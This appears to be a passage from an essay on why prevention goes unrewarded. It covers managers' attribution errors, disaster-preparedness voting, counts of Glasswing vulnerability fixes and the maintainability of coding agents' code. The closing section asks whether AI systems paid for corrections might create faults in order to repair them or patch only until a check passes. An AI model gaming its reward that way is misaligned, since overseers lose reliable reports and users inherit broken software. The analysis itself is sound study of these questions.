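Repenning and Sterman think managers often learn the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee and puts pressure on the staff. Each person finds two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and takes the other four from maintenance and training. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that each person had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure.

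When the neglected machines start to fail, the manager is unlikely to blame pressure applied many months earlier. To the manager, the staff seem to have slacked off again, and more pressure seems to be the answer because it worked last time. Repenning and Sterman call this the *self-confirming attribution error*. Workers make the error harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else's would be found first.

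A company in this position comes to depend on people who can rescue a late project or restart a production line, so it promotes them. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman, "Our culture rewards the heroes", and admitted to having risen that way. The heroes then tend to promote people like themselves. The lack of credit for prevention is therefore partly a result of the trap, but it also makes the trap worse. An employer who praised prevention generously would still get little of it if production targets left no time for it. In the multitask model, effort shifts away from prevention only if there is a bonus, but here a demanding target is enough.

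### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best companies in its industry. It was spending 10 to 30 per cent more for each dollar of plant value, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 per cent lower. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, simulated the problem and concluded that the plants would have to get worse before they got better, because mechanics would need to shut down working machines for maintenance while still repairing broken ones.

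Few plant managers would welcome that advice, so the team turned the simulation into a role-playing game. Players who cut maintenance kept their costs low for a while, but their plant then declined, while those who invested in maintenance saw costs rise and uptime fall before both improved. About 1,200 people had played the game by the end of 1992.

At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 per cent with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent. At 23 comparable plants that didn't adopt it, the time between failures rose by 5 per cent and costs rose by 7 per cent.

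Ledet later took the game to a British Petroleum oil refinery in Lima, Ohio. Maintenance costs there rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and the number of pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. BP had meanwhile announced that it would close the site, but another company bought it in 1998 for $215 million and kept it open.

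One team at the Lima refinery stopped the plant from burning off butane. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known for eight years what was wrong and how to fix it. The refinery had 450 employees and could probably have spared a few of them for two weeks in that time. Repenning and Sterman blame the delay on employees' belief that they had no time for improvement and could never make a difference.

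The simulation shows that a trap can arise without lazy workers or foolish managers, as long as improvement is slow to produce results and competes with production for the same hours. It can't show how often this happens. Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from two programmes at one carmaker and then saw the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied. The pattern may be that common, or the model may be flexible enough to fit most disappointing programmes.

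The comparison between Du Pont's plants is better evidence than the interviews because it includes plants without the programme. But Repenning and Sterman don't report random assignment, and plants with keener managers may have joined first. At Lima, the threat of closure may have caused some of the improvement, since the employees who stayed had chosen to fight for the refinery's future. Many of the Lima figures also come from conference talks about the programme, and such talks seldom report failures.

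### What American voters reward

Voters have no production targets, so the capability trap can't explain how they vote, though the emergency agencies they pay for may fall into it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards.

Researchers combined county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to clear debris. Preparedness included flood control and firefighter training. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

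Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when federal spending there was unusually high. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed the national swing in each year, a method called *fixed effects*. They also adjusted for disaster damage and for the party's previous vote. Simply comparing different counties would mislead, because a county on a flood plain may get more of both kinds of money and may also have long favoured one party.

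Voters rewarded relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, which works out to an estimated $27,000 of relief per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error implies that the same increase in preparedness spending would gain the party little more than a tenth of a point at best, so there was enough data to detect an effect as large as the one for relief.

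However, Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point it had given the president's party at the last election. They adjusted for that earlier vote, but if officials also favoured counties where they could see their party gaining ground, the party would have won some of the votes that seem to have come from relief anyway. Preparedness spending didn't follow earlier votes, so the finding that it won no votes may be more reliable than the finding that relief did.

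Healy and Malhotra then tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness:

- If voters forgot early spending, money spent in the year before an election should have mattered more. It had much the same effect as money spent over three years.
- If voters credited the wrong president for slow projects, those that began and ended within one term should have won votes. They didn't.
- If voters noticed only large projects, reward should have appeared above some level of spending. It didn't.

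Relief won votes when the government paid individuals directly, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. So voters may have been rewarding the money they received rather than the rescue itself. Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether direct payments for preparedness would also win votes, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals. They also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't tell whether voters knew about the preparedness projects.

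### Where the $15 estimate comes from

Voters' failure to reward preparedness matters only if preparedness is worth the money. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on it prevents about $15 of damage. They compared each county's spending over two election cycles with disaster damage in the next cycle, and found that 1 per cent more spending was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so a 0.105 per cent reduction is about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, so each extra dollar prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

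A levee lasts longer than one election cycle, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its effectiveness each year and discounted future savings by a further 4 per cent a year. Each cycle's saving is therefore worth about two thirds as much as the one before, and the total is about $15.

That figure is imprecise. Even if the assumptions about later years are right, the statistical margin of error runs from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects that governments had already chosen, presumably including the most urgent, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next dollar would save less. Other estimates are mostly somewhat lower. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. But even $3 would be a good return, and federal spending per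 person on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.41 before the 1988 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, while relief spending per person rose from $5.00 to $68.18.

### Voters who see the spending and distrust it

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show with a formal model that rational voters could behave the same way. In their model, voters don't know politicians' motives. A politician might build an expensive flood barrier to protect the city or to do a favour for a builder.

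A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can leave a city with too little protection. Suppose that 70 out of 100 politicians are public-spirited and propose a barrier only when the city needs one, which is half the time. The other 30 profit from building contracts and always propose one. Voters can't judge the need themselves. On average, 35 public-spirited politicians and 30 self-interested ones would propose a barrier, so to voters, an incumbent who proposes one has a 35 in 65, or 54 per cent, chance of being public-spirited. An unknown challenger has a 70 per cent chance, so voters prefer the challenger.

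A public-spirited incumbent who wants to stay in office will therefore drop the barrier even when the city needs it, and so will a self-interested incumbent who values the job more than the contract. Once nobody proposes barriers, voters can't infer an incumbent's motives from inaction and have no reason to prefer the challenger. Similarly, Gailmard and Patty's voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

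If this is right, simply publicising prevention could lose a politician votes. Voters would need evidence from someone who didn't stand to gain from the project that it was necessary. Year 2000 repairs posed a similar difficulty, because outsiders couldn't tell useful work from waste.

A model like this shows only that distrust could have produced the election results. Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes an experiment in which leaders could exaggerate to citizens who were deciding how much to contribute to preventing a disaster. When the leaders profited from excessive contributions, citizens trusted them less and contributed less. This shows that distrust can reduce support for prevention, but because the experiment gave leaders a motive to exaggerate, it can't show how much voters suspect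 exaggeration when officials propose an ordinary levee.

### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra inferred voters' preferences from how they voted, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after the Covid-19 pandemic had become less prominent. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention over relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities preferred prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Preference for prevention was also strong in the second survey.

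People sometimes give the answer they think a researcher wants. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues first asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, before mentioning either prevention or relief. About 30 per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent relief. Respondents also kept their preference for prevention after reading up to ten arguments for relief.

The wording may still have made prevention more appealing. Gilens and colleagues described it as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending would work, and people would rather avoid a flood than clean up after one. A real levee may fail, or the river may never rise high enough for it to be needed, and Gilens and colleagues didn't ask how sure people would need to be before they paid for one.

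In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median answer gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, and find it somewhat puzzling that people don't want more. Gilens and colleagues cite the same number as evidence of strong support, since preparedness received only about 6 per cent of the combined federal spending in Healy and Malhotra's data.

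Both descriptions are accurate, but 48 per cent is weaker support than you would expect from the 69 per cent in the other survey. Some people may also have split the money nearly evenly because they didn't know the right answer. When Bechtel and Mannino asked about a local dam that would cost $2 million and reduce future flood damage by about $20 million, more than 30 per cent of respondents were opposed or indifferent. However, respondents had just read that some people thought the dam wasn't worth building because the river flooded only once every ten years.

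Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of their sample that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average allocation for preparedness from about $44 million to $50 million. The increase was small given the size of the claimed saving, so ignorance of the benefits probably isn't the main reason people don't allocate more. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference.

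### Hypothetical governors and real ballots

Gilens and colleagues also asked about votes in the 2021 survey. Each respondent considered four versions of a governor seeking re-election: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who hadn't, one who had increased spending on relief and one who hadn't. Governors who spent more were described as having raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

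These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They also count somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's argument, because respondents rewarded the governor without any evidence that the spending was necessary. When Gilens and colleagues offered possible corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents didn't find it especially persuasive. But a hypothetical governor is easier to trust than a real one whose family could profit from prevention spending. None of these respondents had recently lost a house and received a relief payment, which may be when relief wins most of its votes.

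Gilens and colleagues found 12 state ballot measures devoted to natural disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures put 11 of them to voters at general elections, and nine (82 per cent) passed, compared with 75 per cent of all measures referred in this way. At that overall rate, about eight of the 11 would have passed, so the results show that prevention is about as popular as other proposals, but not that it is more popular. They also don't show whether voters prefer prevention to relief. Some of the votes took place soon after disasters, when legislators could expect voters to be sympathetic.

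Gilens and colleagues could compare a poll with the result for one measure, a Californian flood-protection bond in 2006. About 60 per cent of likely voters with an opinion said they would support it, and 64 per cent of voters did. People seem to have meant what they told the pollsters, though the vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina. They were also voting specifically on flood protection, which they can't do in a presidential election.

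Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, as telling officials who assume voters won't reward prevention, "you are wrong". This overstates the study's finding, which is that voters would reward prevention if they knew about it, but the presidents Healy and Malhotra studied got no reward for it.

### Politicians who expect no thanks

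Officials may contribute to the problem by misreading their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary, people who had seen their state's spending figures thought it should spend about six times as much as it did on each. Survey respondents can easily ask for more of everything, but these answers show some support for preparedness, even if no more than for relief.

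Legislators, however, believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise a new flood barrier, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it. Acting on the belief therefore makes it seem correct at the next election, much as a manager who believes workers are lazy produces the evidence for that belief by acting on it.

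Correcting the belief might not be enough. Legislators in the survey also reported that they respond less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. Gilens and colleagues suggest this may be because people who have just lost their homes press their case harder than all the residents of a city that might flood one day. A legislator could therefore know that most voters want a levee and still give priority to the few who call about relief.

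Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for disasters when ruling elites have a motive and the state has the capacity. If that is right, voters' gratitude is only one of several things that could make prevention happen.

### How people can want prevention and not vote for it

The surveys and the election results seem to conflict, but they can both be right if voters learn about relief but not prevention. People who receive a relief payment know about it, while people whose street didn't flood may never hear that a federal grant paid for the drains. Suppose hearing about a prevention project raised support among real voters by around ten percentage points, as reading about the hypothetical governor did among survey respondents. If only one voter in a hundred heard about the project, the president's party would gain a tenth of a point, which could easily go undetected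 in Healy and Malhotra's data.

Project Impact, a federal programme, offers some support for this explanation. In the late 1990s, it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. It also involved local businesses and community leaders, which presumably made the work more visible. Healy and Malhotra report that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. They warn that other differences between the counties could explain this result.

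But lack of information doesn't explain everything. Disasters get plenty of news coverage, and clearing debris must be among the more visible things a government does, yet it earned presidents no votes. Perhaps people vote on what they personally receive, but sincerely tell survey researchers what they think would be best for the country.

People can also sincerely want prevention but care more about something else on election day. Surveys about disasters may miss this because their questions make people think about disasters. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of the drop comes from asking for one concern instead of two, but that is unlikely to account for all of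 it.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Healy and Malhotra suggest measuring news coverage. Researchers could check whether presidents gained votes from preparedness in counties where local newspapers had reported it. That would be a useful start, but editors may cover a project because local people already care about it, so coverage and votes could rise together without the coverage winning the votes.

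An experiment in a real election would be more convincing. Researchers could find districts where an incumbent had completed a flood project and randomly assign the precincts to four groups. Households in the first group would get a factual letter about the project. The second group would get the same letter with an independent auditor's finding that the project was necessary and fairly priced. The third would get a letter about relief spending, and the fourth a letter about something unrelated. The researchers would compare the incumbent's vote across the groups and survey a sample of households to check that people had read the letters.

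| Why preparedness earns no votes | Effect of the plain letter on the incumbent's vote | Effect of the letter with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Voters don't know about it | Gain | Gain |
| Voters know enough but don't value it | None | None |
| Voters suspect the politician's motives | None, or a loss | Gain |

If only the audited letter produced a gain, the result would need careful interpretation, because the audit might have reassured voters about the politician's motives or convinced them that the flood project would work. The survey should therefore ask about both. If precinct results typically varied by four points for unrelated reasons, the study would need about 250 precincts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect. Researchers would also have to send the letters on behalf of no party and accept that the letters might change who won.

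A company could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning its teams to three groups. In the first, it would protect several hours a week for maintenance. In the second, it would tell managers every month which faults their engineers had prevented. In the third, it would do both. If protected hours alone reduced breakdowns, lack of time was probably the main obstacle. If teams left the hours unused unless managers also heard which faults had been prevented, lack of credit mattered too. The company would have to run the experiment for at least a year, because the teams with protected hours might well look worse in the first few months.

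## Whether counts of fixes track the condition of software

A company that ran this experiment would have to count breakdowns for a year. Most software teams already have an easier figure to hand, the number of defects they have fixed. Even an honest count may be a poor guide to the condition of the software, because

defects now = defects at the start + defects added since − defects removed since,

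and a count of fixes covers only the last term. If two teams each fix 100 defects in a year, but one adds 20 new defects and the other adds 200, the first team's software has improved and the second's has got worse.

Fix counts would still be a fair proxy if the other two terms stayed much the same across teams and years. Recent data on security flaws and AI coding agents suggest that they often don't.

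### From suspected flaw to patch

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

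| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The top row includes many unchecked findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the row as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced. By November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. The rate may be lower for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. "Confirmed" also includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without this review, in some cases at their request.

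In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave several reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing the fix. Many were overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period can't explain much of the November figure. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those early reports would still have no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic may since have withdrawn some of those reports as mistakes or duplicates, however.

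### Two counts of the same repairs

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the two records in September and found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger but 421 patches on the dashboard. In November the figures were 217 and 629. In about two months, the number of fixes rose by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, used the ledger's smaller number and called the results "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The dashboard doesn't explain the difference.

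Both records also leave out most of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) says that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, and those repairs never appear in the ledger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, based on a survey of only some partners. Companies can usually patch their own code faster than volunteers can handle a stranger's report. Within three weeks of releasing a security tool for businesses, Anthropic reported that customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

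Counting reports was also difficult. Anthropic's total of flaws reported to maintainers was lower in November than in October because its staff had found many duplicates and stopped counting them, though the maintainers had still received those reports.

A count of fixes also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one, and raters disagree about severity. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

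Some reports don't lead to a fix because there is nothing to fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws by October. Anthropic's new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity.

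VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94 per cent figure. It is weak evidence against the figure, which applies to findings that outside firms have reviewed, because the new service leaves the reviewing to maintainers. But it shows how much work a maintainer can put into reports without making the software any safer.

### Why these counts don't give the chance of a break-in

Even if Anthropic's records were perfect, a computer's owner would still want to know how likely an intruder is to get in, and that depends on the flaws that remain.

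Suppose each flaw in a program has an independent 2 per cent chance of letting an intruder in this year. A program with 10 flaws then has an 18 per cent chance of a break-in, and fixing five of them lowers it to 10 per cent. A program with 100 flaws has an 87 per cent chance, and fixing 50 lowers it only to 64 per cent. The second program has had ten times as many fixes and is still much more likely to be broken into. Real flaws differ enormously in how useful they are to an intruder, so the number of fixes is an even poorer measure of how secure real software is.

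The number of fixes also depends on how hard people look. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Its engineers had a better tool for finding existing flaws, and Firefox presumably hadn't become ten times worse in two versions.

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but acknowledges that users may not have installed it yet. Until they do, the published fix can even help an intruder, who can study it to work out what was wrong.

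Counting attacks might be another way to judge the condition of software. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. By November, VulnCheck knew of only two exploited vulnerabilities among the 442 it attributed to Anthropic.

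Garrity argues from the low rate that the danger was exaggerated. But we would expect a low rate either if the flaws were harmless or if Glasswing was helping maintainers fix them before intruders could exploit them. A quiet New Year likewise fitted both accounts of Y2K. Many of the 1,061 were also recent. Exploited vulnerabilities in that period were attacked an average of 80 days after publication, and Glasswing began only in April. VulnCheck also can't count attacks that nobody noticed. Even a complete count would give the share of flaws that intruders used, not the share of systems they entered, and a single flaw in a popular program could expose thousands of organisations.

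Comparing independent searches could roughly show how many flaws are left. If one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, of which 40 were already on the first list, the first search probably catches about half of what is there. That suggests about 200 flaws, of which 60 remain undiscovered. Duplicates can therefore be a good sign, since a search that keeps finding the same flaws may be running out of new ones. The 1,654 duplicates that VulnCheck holds against Anthropic are harder to interpret because Anthropic's searches aren't independent. They all use Claude models, which may keep finding the same easy flaws and missing the same difficult ones.

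### Flaws that nobody writes

About two thirds of the Anthropic findings with published entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it or keeps using space it has given up. The programming languages C and C++ largely leave it to the programmer to avoid these errors. Rust, a newer language, is called *memory-safe* because it prevents nearly all of them. Checks made before the program runs reject code that could keep using space it has given up. Most attempts to read or write outside the proper space are detected only while the program is running, when another check halts the program before the read or write happens.

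Google has been writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages, while leaving much of the old code unchanged. It reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and below 20 per cent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in their share over those years was not simply due to other flaws becoming more common.

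Those totals can't show how much Rust contributed, because Google might also have got better at testing its C++. Comparing flaws per line of code in each language is more useful. In November 2025 Google said its C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. At that rate, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000, but Google had found only one in roughly that much Rust, and fixed it before release.

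Prevention can be measured here because the C and C++ code serves as a baseline. A count of fixes would credit the Rust programmers with one repair. A bug bounty would have paid outsiders for reporting each of the 5,000 flaws but nothing for avoiding them.

The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to search the old code, and Google's engineers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust. But such a large difference is hard to explain this way. Even if Google had missed 99 of every 100 memory errors in its Rust code, the code would have only 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

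Rust has limits, too. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that allowed someone to skip the login and gain an administrator's powers, and a memory-safe language doesn't prevent mistakes of that sort. It doesn't prevent every memory error either, because programmers can switch off some of the checks. Anthropic locates one such error in a Rust file in the network monitor Suricata. If a manager paid programmers for a low number of flaws per line, they could also improve their score by writing longer code.

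### What coding agents leave behind

Coding agents are AI systems that can read code, edit it and run its tests. Standard benchmarks such as SWE-bench give an agent a real request from a software project, usually a bug report, and check the agent's changes with tests it can't see. The score is the share of requests the agent resolves.

This is an event-based score, though a careful one, since the agent must also keep existing features working. But every task starts from a clean copy of code that human developers wrote, so an agent loses no points for leaving messy code behind.

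In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of certain functions (named blocks of code that do one job) from a project and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the same tests as the human original. The agent then tried to resolve the benchmark's original issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. The table shows the percentage of issues each model resolved on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with long changes that often affect several files.

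| Model | Starting from human code | Starting from agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | 45.2 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

Across four benchmarks, the agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 comparisons. Patel and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and one benchmark had only 16 tasks on which all the models could be compared, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. But in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, it succeeded from the human code 64 per cent of the time.

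Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause. Common measures of code quality, such as how many paths run through a function, didn't predict which starting point would lead to success, but differences in how the two versions handled bad input or errors did. For instance, the agent's code sometimes returned an empty value where the human code would have raised an error. The existing tests didn't catch these differences, but the next change could depend on them. When the agent had altered this kind of behaviour, the odds that only the human code would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. Most of the failures remain unexplained.

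### Tests that an earlier change broke

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied agents using their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three real changes each, from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code at that point and once from its own earlier code. Pan and colleagues tested five agent systems, each with two models, which gave 1,996 pairs of results.

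Agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the gap.

Pan and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a task as a success only if the tests from all earlier tasks also pass. On this measure, agents succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time when they started from the developers' code and 19.6 per cent when they started from their own. This 14-point gap is two and a half times as large as the gap when each task is scored separately.

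The main reason is that agents inherited faults and left them in place. In 68 per cent of the later tasks, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests when the task began, and only 1.9 per cent of those tasks ended with every test passing. In one example, an agent wrote a faulty routine for splitting text into lines, reused it in the next task and failed that task too. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. This is a little harsh on the agents, since they couldn't see the tests and weren't told to repair earlier work, but a maintainer would still be left with the faults.

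### Where the studies agree

Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage to agents starting from their own code rather than the developers' when the inherited code passed every earlier test. Excluding tasks that an earlier change had already completed, agents succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time from their own code and 54.3 per cent from the developers'. The margin of error rules out a disadvantage of more than half a percentage point. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found that agent code was often a worse starting point even though it had passed its tests.

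The choice of tasks may account for this. Half of Pan and colleagues' projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical change affected 17 lines. Patel and colleagues found their largest drop on a benchmark drawn from professional codebases, where changes are longer. Patel and colleagues' follow-up issue also depended on code the agent had just written, whereas 55 of Pan and colleagues' 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. The models also differed, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are now more than a year old.

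In both studies, an agent could resolve an issue and still leave the code in a condition that made the next issue harder to resolve. Neither study found this damage with standard measures of code quality, though Pan and colleagues had only 36 cases in which agent code that passed its tests did worse, too few to rule much out.

Patel and colleagues describe two other benchmarks from 2026 that follow agents through repeated changes. SlopCodeBench tracks how the code drifts as agents keep modifying it, and relies partly on measures of code quality. SWE-CI tracks the share of tests that pass after successive edits, on the assumption that good early decisions make later changes easier. They all turn the condition of a codebase into a score in different ways:

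| Benchmark | What earns a good score |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Resolving one issue in the developers' code |
| Patel and colleagues' test | Writing code on which an agent can resolve the next issue |
| SWE-Maintain | Resolving the next task with all earlier tests still passing |
| SWE-CI | Keeping tests passing through a series of edits |
| SlopCodeBench | Keeping the code in good shape through a series of edits |

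SWE-CI comes closest to scoring the condition of the world over time. Its weakness, which Pan and colleagues see in sequential benchmarks generally, is that a falling score may only mean that the later tasks are harder. Running the same task from the developers' code solves this, but requires a human-written version of every step. SlopCodeBench can detect clumsy code that passes every test. However, if the usual quality measures don't predict whether the next change will succeed, it isn't clear how much an owner should worry about a bad score. A bad score might matter more to human programmers, but neither Patel and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues asked any to do the follow-up work.

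### What fix counts are good for

Patching a real flaw is worthwhile, however many others remain. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate for a fake bank website. The maintainers have fixed it, and the attack no longer works on updated devices. Anthropic reasonably treats the number of patches as a more reliable guide to its impact than the number of flaws reviewers have confirmed.

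Managing a backlog also requires counting it. Suppose a project receives four serious reports every two weeks and its only maintainer can fix one in that time. The backlog grows by 78 a year, although the maintainer completes 26 repairs and may appear to be doing well. Counting both reports and repairs shows that the project needs another maintainer more than it needs another scan. Anthropic's totals revealed this kind of bottleneck within weeks. They also let outsiders question its progress. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He could see the first problem only because Anthropic had published the number.

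This defence assumes that a repair removes more trouble than it adds, and whether it does depends on how thoroughly somebody checks it. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked with the model GPT-5.6-Luna in Pan and colleagues' study, it resolved 55 per cent of the later tasks from the developers' code, but only 41 per cent without breaking something that an earlier change had established. About a quarter of its successful repairs therefore broke something else, and the usual count would have included them all.

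A team could count a repair only if every earlier test still passes. The count would be lower but would track the condition of the software more closely, as long as somebody kept writing good tests. The team could also list new faults beside the repairs. But it would have to look for new faults as diligently as it looked for old ones, and it would have little reason to do so if its managers saw only the number of repairs.

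## What AI systems learn when they are paid for corrections

A team whose managers see only its repairs might overlook new faults, or even add some. The imported dirt and the neglected disk were hypothetical examples of such self-made faults, and the program that rode its simulated bicycle in circles was a simple system from 1998. Language models offer a better test because researchers often train them to correct their own mistakes.

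A system that earns credit for corrections might cause faults in order to repair them. It might also repair faults only until the check passes, or neglect to prevent them because repairing them earns just as much credit. The evidence is much better for some of these behaviours than for others.

### The SCoRe bonus

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set out to teach Google's Gemini models to correct themselves. The model answers a question, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to work out which it was. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones, and its score on a set of maths problems fell from 52.6 per cent at the first attempt to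 41.4 per cent at the second.

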